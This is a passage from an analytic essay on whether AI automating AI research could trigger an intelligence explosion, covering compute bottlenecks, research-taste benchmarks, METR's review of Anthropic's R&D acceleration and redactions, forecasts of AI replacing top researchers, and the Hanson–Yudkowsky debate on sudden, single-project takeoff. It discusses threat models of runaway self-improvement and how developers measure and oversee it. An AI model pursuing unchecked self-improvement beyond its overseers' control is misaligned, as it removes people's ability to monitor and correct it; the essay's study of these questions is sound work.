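| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
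| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Estimates of σ from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between twofold and a hundredfold. Forethought gives good reasons not to rely on them. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or more intelligent. Forethought's own guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, is that σ for AI research lies between 0.83 and 1. Limited computing power would then do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could slow the later stages a great deal. Even within that range, the table shows a threefold difference in speed once labour has grown a thousandfold.

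### Can more thinking replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the company's staff, wages, research computing power and the price of renting chips. They then looked at how much computing power per employee rose as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If it rises by 2 per cent when the relative price falls by 1 per cent, σ is 2.

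The first estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes. Researchers with few chips could then make up for the shortage by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

However, larger models may need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the company's largest training runs) it could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

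One version uses the price of a calculation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more computing power that its share of their spending rose, as happens when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. If companies spend a rising share of their budgets on something that is becoming more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

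What an explosion requires depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to software research (r) must exceed 1, as in the previous section. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, so r would have to exceed 3, well above any of the paper's central estimates. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

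Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs that year. The two ratios differ 27-fold, perhaps partly because the sources draw the line between research and training differently.

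A change in the ratio over time would affect σ, but an error of constant size would not. The second version is especially vulnerable because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first is also fragile, because calculating chip prices differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as similar.

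A year later, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence mixed. They agreed that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

### Getting more from the same chips

AI researchers could get more out of a fixed supply of chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and writing more efficient code. Forethought adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is a strong objection to a σ of zero, though Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady progress quite weak.

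Forethought also argues that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Suppose a company has enough research computing power for ten experiments the size of its largest training run. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the training run and the experiments both become twice as productive, but the company can still run only ten experiments of that size. More efficient algorithms therefore help only to the extent that researchers can learn from experiments that are small by current standards.

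Developers already make some predictions about large models from very small ones. But small experiments can mislead, and would have understated the value of the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training computing power T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A above 10 adds no capability until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that AI works like this. They suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the scale they have, and past data can't show how many such algorithms exist.

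For this reason, Ho and Whitfill think the debate needs experiments more than further analysis of historical data. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, and using AI agents in place of people to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expect little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, the two are probably complements.

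*RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent has to divide a budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget and keep everything else the same, which could show how much agents depend on computing power when they work on small models. The same test at the frontier would take enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

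Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent after allowing for limits on computing power. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective computing power for training within a year, without new hardware. The wide range is reasonable because nobody has yet run the decisive experiments.

### Growth spurts

Even with plenty of chips, AI may be able to improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

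1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2. Each then costs ½, so the total cost is 1 and overall efficiency, A, is 1. If AI improves only the second process, the first doubling of its efficiency, A₂, raises A by 33 per cent, the second by 20, the third by 11 and the fourth by 6. The first process still costs ½ however efficient the second becomes, so A can never exceed 2.

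If AI doubled A₂ every month, progress would surge in the first two months and almost stop within half a year. The feedback from better algorithms to better AI would also weaken. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but once that process is nine times as efficient as the first, the same improvement adds only 0.1 per cent. A feedback loop that could sustain itself at first could by then be far too weak to do so.

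The limit of two comes from the equal starting costs. If AI could improve the processes that make up 99 per cent of the cost, the limit would be a hundredfold. A stall can also end if AI learns to improve the remaining process, so progress might come in a series of spurts. Someone who measured the loop during a spurt would overestimate how long it could last, and during a stall might wrongly conclude that it had ended.

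Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as when engineers make an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with a model's basic design, where checking takes more. If they are right, a disproportionate share of the early gains will come from work that is easy to test, and those gains will be weak evidence of how well AI would do on work that is harder to test.

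### Research that AI cannot yet do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, generalises the calculation about coding. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, the speed of research relative to people working alone would be

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one kind of research task can replace another. If AI can do 30 per cent of the tasks (α) and σ is zero, research can become at most 1.43 times as fast, as in the coding example. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 2.5 times. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 10 times with a σ of zero and about 370 times with a σ of 0.61. A few tasks that only people can do can therefore slow research a little or a great deal, depending on how well other work can replace them.

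Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs two things to happen quickly enough. The share of work that only people can do has to shrink, or people become the bottleneck. Each chip also has to get more done on the tasks AI has already taken over, or the same chips have to cover more and more tasks with less computing power for each.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes successfully in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that remains for people, though only some of the growth in time horizons came from better software.

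Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. In another 37 per cent, automation was fast enough but efficiency was not. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. But his results suggest that the amount of work AI can get from each chip is more likely to be the limit than tasks only people can do. Chan and colleagues similarly think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

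The weak point in Tadepalli's estimate is that it treats long tasks as hard and short ones as easy. An expert might need only an hour to decide whether a surprising result is real, or whether a line of research deserves another year. Tadepalli's method wrongly implies that AI took over such decisions long ago.

Researchers call the ability to make good judgements about research "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested two parts of it, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It gave 20 AI models eight research problems and allowed 40 hours on a single advanced chip for each attempt. The models described the experiments they wanted, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran them, so differences in coding ability did not affect the comparison. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

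The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the model to get the same results (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, leading models have doubled their performance every three months since December 2025. If the result holds for frontier research, better judgement could provide much of the benefit of extra chips, as Forethought expects.

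The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration, even though newer models need far less computing power to reach a given result. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems in advance, deliberately picking ones that were easy to check and gave quick feedback. The results therefore don't measure how well models choose problems worth solving, the part of research taste that takes longest to evaluate.

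More computing power may not help an AI agent whose judgement is poor. In an earlier test, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave an agent much faster chips and had it redo eight research projects three times each. The average review score of its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concluded that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by computing power. As agents get better at designing experiments, computing power could become the bottleneck, so a test of one generation of agents is a poor guide to what will limit the next.

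### Data and narrow progress

Language models depend on human writing, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also find it hard to produce useful examples for a system that surpasses them.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly escaped this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training method, run a test and see what happens. In biology, feedback may come from a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives an ambiguous result.

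How much a data shortage would limit software progress depends on what that progress consists of. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study which found that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data, which would ease the shortage. They also cite an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers can benefit only once from filtering bad text out of a training set, but AI could help with other kinds of data for much longer, for example by inventing new practice problems and checking the answers.

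Ho and Whitfill propose training models with old and new data and algorithms under controlled conditions to measure how much of the gains come from each. If most came from data, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely but still possible, because AI can also improve data.

If learning depends on checkable answers, AI could improve very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore become much better at AI research, and at similar work in mathematics and software, while improving slowly at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract.

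For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 1 per cent in one week, 2 per cent in the next and 4 per cent in the week after. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 0.4 per cent in the first week, 0.2 per cent in the second and 0.1 per cent in the third, broad capability grows by a steady 0.4 per cent a week. The company's engineers would see efficiency accelerate rapidly, while most of its customers would notice nothing unusual.

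AI research might split in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think that agents could keep raising scores on existing tests without finding the major ideas that would let models learn efficiently in new situations. But an agent that was only trying to raise a test score might find one of those ideas, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while people use them. Progress could then spread quickly to work that has no answer key.

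Chan and colleagues also think that AI might surpass people in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so generally, and that this would give society more time to respond. Society would have less time in computer security itself, where AI can already search for weaknesses in software and test whether an attack works.

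## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, which took the 80 per cent figure from Anthropic's own report, *When AI builds itself*. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code each quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The company said its AI could not yet build its own successor, but might be able to sooner than most institutions were ready for.

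Such figures do not measure how fast AI is improving. Researchers can measure at least four things: how much of the code AI writes, how much each researcher gets done, how fast research produces better algorithms, and how fast models become more capable. A large rise in one may lead to only a small rise in the next.

The share of code written by AI is the least informative of the four. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code and people still write as much as they used to, the total has risen fivefold. But if people write only a fifth as much as they used to, the total hasn't risen at all, and they may have exchanged typing for reviewing. Similarly, the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's internal use of coding models shows that researchers use far more AI, but not how much they gain from it.

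### From more code to better models

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. METR (2026) published his calculation in July. It uses a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which researchers' code output rises, β is the share of working time they spent on coding before AI, and U is the factor by which their total output rises. If M is 8 and β is a half, U is 2.83. Total output rises less than code output because the other half of their job is as slow as before.

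The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ, is 1. Changing σ to 0.5 or 2 makes little difference, since an eightfold rise in code then implies a 2.7-fold or 2.9-fold rise in output, respectively. If σ were zero, so that every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could not have used more than twice as much code, however easy it became to write. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

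This conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much now as before. One of Kwa's readers described a team that could test more product ideas because code was easier to produce, but found good ones about as often as before. METR had found in March that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. Anthropic counts only code that it has accepted, but accepted code can still be wordy. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful output has risen fourfold and researchers are only twice as productive. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

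More productive researchers still have to share chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress in algorithms is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If labour becomes 2.83 times as productive and the supply of chips follows its usual trend, algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast.

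Better algorithms are only one source of better models, because developers also keep increasing the computing power they use for training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to rise twice as fast. This implies that algorithms normally account for between half and two-thirds of the growth in capability. The table uses these figures to trace how an eightfold rise in code affects the models.

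| Measure | Rise | Why the next rise is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8-fold | Coding was only half of the job |
| Output per researcher | 2.8-fold | Experiments also need chips |
| Speed of progress in algorithms | 1.8-fold | Training computing power grows no faster than before |
| Rate of capability gain | 1.4- to 1.5-fold | – |

The final figure could be larger, because AI also helps researchers to read, plan and analyse results, or smaller, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. The table shows that eight times as much code is compatible with a fairly modest acceleration, but because it leaves out these effects, it doesn't predict how fast Anthropic's models should be improving.

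### Asking researchers and timing them

Companies can skip the first of these steps by asking researchers how much more they get done. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, questioned this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent on their answers, and suggested that Anthropic stop publishing such surveys if it did not think they were meaningful.

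METR had similar complaints about an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that the risks from automated research were low. In a review that May, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it, and noted that much of the remaining evidence was not public.

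In its own survey that month, METR asked separately about speed and value. It defined speed as the difference in how long tasks take, and value as what a worker's team or managers would find valuable. An analyst who now makes ten charts in an hour instead of one is ten times as fast, but if the team needed only one, the other nine add almost nothing. Someone who thinks of speed when asked about productivity could therefore greatly overstate the gain.

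A controlled experiment doesn't rely on people's impressions. METR ran one in early 2025, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and found that AI slowed them down. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, it reported in February 2026 that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who were running several agents at once. It thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

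Surveys and experiments of this kind compare people's work with and without AI, so a company can't raise the result just by hiring more staff or buying more chips. But they measure only individual workers, and a company full of faster workers might still have to wait for its own experiments to finish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how fast models are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used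 the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear definition of success. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

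Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes that explanation much less plausible. Anthropic's estimates of the speedup had also been rising, from at least 1.5-fold for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7-fold in its assessment of a later Haiku model.

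METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and again stressed its uncertainty. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

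The 80 per cent figure is hard to check because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on evidence it was not allowed to show. METR wrote that even this evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

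METR disclosed other weaknesses. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

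*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described how Anthropic had presented similar evidence in August. Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

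The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference mattered because 2 was Anthropic's own threshold. Its safety policy defines AI research as dramatically accelerated when capability rises at least twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had crossed this threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the definition. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

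### How productive would researchers have to be?

Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher. If capability is rising twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to research, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in speed, so researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive.

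That would be enough only to start the acceleration. Suppose a company had to double its research labour every year to maintain its pace, because each discovery was harder than the last. To maintain twice the pace, it must quadruple its labour every year. If hiring still only doubles it, AI has to supply another doubling each year. Cotra guessed that after several months of faster progress, the gain from AI must have reached about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelvefold.

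She said a tenfold gain of this kind is like giving every researcher ten days to work in for each calendar day, which is different from having ten times as many staff. She doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect however many people it hired.

The twelvefold and tenfold estimates are close, but both are uncertain. The staff's figure has all the weaknesses of earlier surveys, and Cotra's rises steeply with METR's central estimate. If capability were rising only 1.4 times as fast as before, by her method algorithms would have to be improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the initial gain in labour would be about threefold, close to Kwa's estimate for coding alone. The evidence on productivity is therefore compatible with both a doubling and a much smaller acceleration.

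### What else could explain faster progress?

The most obvious alternative explanation was more computing power for training, but METR is confident that this was not the cause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of Anthropic's training computing power have usually been too high.

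But METR is confident only about computing power for training, not for experiments. Tadepalli argues that once AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. In Greenblatt's model, if labour were the only input to have risen above its old trend, it must have become 5.3 times as productive. But labour and research computing power each rising to 2.5 times their trend would produce the same speed-up, and AI would then account for little more than half of it. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the whole acceleration below 50 per cent.

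The argument about incentives is convincing, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but the argument doesn't show how much research computing power Anthropic added. In a sense, AI also caused the additional spending by making each experiment more worthwhile. The two explanations lead to quite different forecasts. Better models could keep making researchers more productive even if the company bought no more chips, whereas an acceleration that depended on rapidly expanding computing power would weaken when the expansion slowed.

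Extra staff are a less likely explanation. Companies were already expanding quickly during the earlier period, so only hiring well above that trend could have sped up progress. Cotra calculates that doubling the rate of capability gain would take at least a fourfold increase in labour beyond the usual growth. Large teams also tend to duplicate work.

A new training method is harder to rule out as a cause of the faster progress. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before anyone credited AI with doing much AI research. AI time horizons, as measured by METR, began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from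 the results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. People can therefore nearly double the pace of progress with one good idea, so a second doubling, beginning in late 2025, doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible. However, METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within the faster period. The move to reasoning models therefore can't explain the new acceleration unless its effects were still growing.

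Anthropic may also have been catching up. When Mythos appeared, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company had been behind on Epoch's index and that one model should not change estimates of the trend much. He also considered a one-off increase in training computing power as an explanation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and might be about five times as large. METR's later evidence weakens both explanations, because the faster trend continued in newer models and METR ruled out training computing power as the cause.

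Catching up could still account for part of the gap between METR's estimates. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers might tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. If the first explanation is right, 1.4-fold may be the more accurate estimate for Anthropic too.

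Combining the estimates gives a range of about 1.2 to 1.7 for how many times as fast AI alone made progress. The high figure comes from an acceleration of 1.9 with 80 per cent of the increase due to AI, and the low figure from an acceleration of 1.4 with half of the increase due to AI. The public evidence doesn't rule out either figure. Both are compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, as implied by the estimate that each index point raises productivity by 9 per cent, less than the 15 per cent needed.

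### Better measures of progress

Tests can distort the trend because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of them, which leaves little room for scores to show further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

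Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems, since developers can't improve it by training a model on the format of a particular exam. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems or follow instructions. People often express it as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

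In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the exchange but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay at the same loss and still produce a far more capable model. It also doesn't separate AI's contribution to an improvement from that of people or chips.

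Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, tries to measure AI's contribution directly. It proposes that developers publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The figures on computing power would help to test Tadepalli's explanation. The share of research performed by AI comes closer to measuring automation than a count of code does, but AI can do a large share of the work and still contribute a small share of the value. For example, if AI runs every experiment and a person chooses which ones to run, AI does most of the work, but the result depends heavily on the person.

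Counts of discoveries would provide a check that doesn't rely on any company's private data. In a note METR published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. But such counts can rise because more people are looking, and an unweighted count gives a trivial software flaw as much weight as a major theorem. The note also came before the large mathematical results of that autumn, which show that AI can greatly speed up discovery in fields where answers are easy to check.

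### What agents still get wrong

AI has a much poorer record when it does research by itself than when it helps people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the study dates from July. But it shows that someone who measures progress by code or completed experiments could count a project as a success when an expert would reject it.

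The outcome fits METR's finding that AI does not yet make major contributions to model training on its own, and Epoch AI's test, in which models fell well short of a human training method. AI could still be speeding up research a lot. An agent that can't run a project may save an experienced researcher most of a working week, because the researcher can discard its bad ideas and keep the rest.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR found no obvious obstacle to AI research accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so outsiders can't tell which ones it considered, such as the supply of chips for experiments or the judgement needed to choose experiments, or how strong its evidence was.

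### From a doubling to a forecast

METR's report surprised many forecasters, including some at METR. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. If better models keep speeding up research, and faster research keeps producing better models, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd instead extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

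The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. All the forecasters who contributed to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

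These forecasts largely depend on the same evidence from the same company, so they don't independently confirm the acceleration. They are also sensitive to how much AI is speeding up progress, which is the hardest part of that evidence to check. If progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and AI was contributing little a year ago, its effect has grown very quickly and might soon be much larger. If progress is only 1.2 times as fast, most of the recent change had other causes, and extrapolating it would tell us little about how AI will affect the pace of research next year. Developers could narrow that range by publishing how much computing power they use for experiments, which Anthropic has proposed to measure.

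## Would the change be gradual and widespread, or sudden and confined to one project?

METR's evidence of faster progress comes from one company. If the acceleration continues, it could stay inside that company until its models were far beyond anyone else's, or it could reach competitors, suppliers and customers within months. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to change the world very quickly, but they disagreed about where it would happen. Hanson gave a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent.

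### Three eras of growth

Hanson based his forecast on economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided the human past into three eras. The economy grew at a fairly steady rate within each era, and the rate jumped between them.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the era before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
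| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

He used population to measure the hunter-gatherer economy. Each change of era took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

If the next jump were of similar size, growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast. Hanson concluded that the economy would take a week to a month to double, but his own figures give three weeks to three months. His later forecast of a doubling every few months is closer to those figures. He thought that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from the trend, and might grow a millionfold in the following two years.

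Only an invention that affects nearly the whole economy could do this. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so Hanson looked for something that could replace human labour. Machines that did most mental work as well as people would be enough, even if they got no more intelligent after that, because factories could produce them much faster than families can raise and educate children.

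Two jumps are a very small sample, and Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue. The eras are also partly a matter of interpretation. Hanson's figures for the past 7,000 years come from the economic historian Bradford DeLong. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* also uses DeLong's estimates, but lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doublings took roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. That looks like one long acceleration, which would lead us to expect growth to pass through every intermediate speed. However, the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years and the next was taking even longer, which fits Hanson's steady industrial era better.

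### Brains that stayed the same

Yudkowsky raised the same objection to these growth rates as to Kurzweil's chart of Moore's law. People with nearly the same brains produced all of this growth, so it is a poor guide to what faster or better minds would do. He also pointed out that trends can break even when minds stay the same, as when house prices rose for a long time and then fell.

Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth on many cases, while Yudkowsky had invented his own and tested them on very few. He also thought that if changes to the mind matter most, as Yudkowsky held, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. As far as Hanson could tell, all three had sped it up by similar amounts.

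Yudkowsky answered that the size of a population or an economy is a poor measure of how fast designs are improving. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20 per cent better at hunting but needs 10 per cent more energy. It will replace the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits will then support fewer wolves. A biologist who counted only wolves would think evolution had gone backwards.

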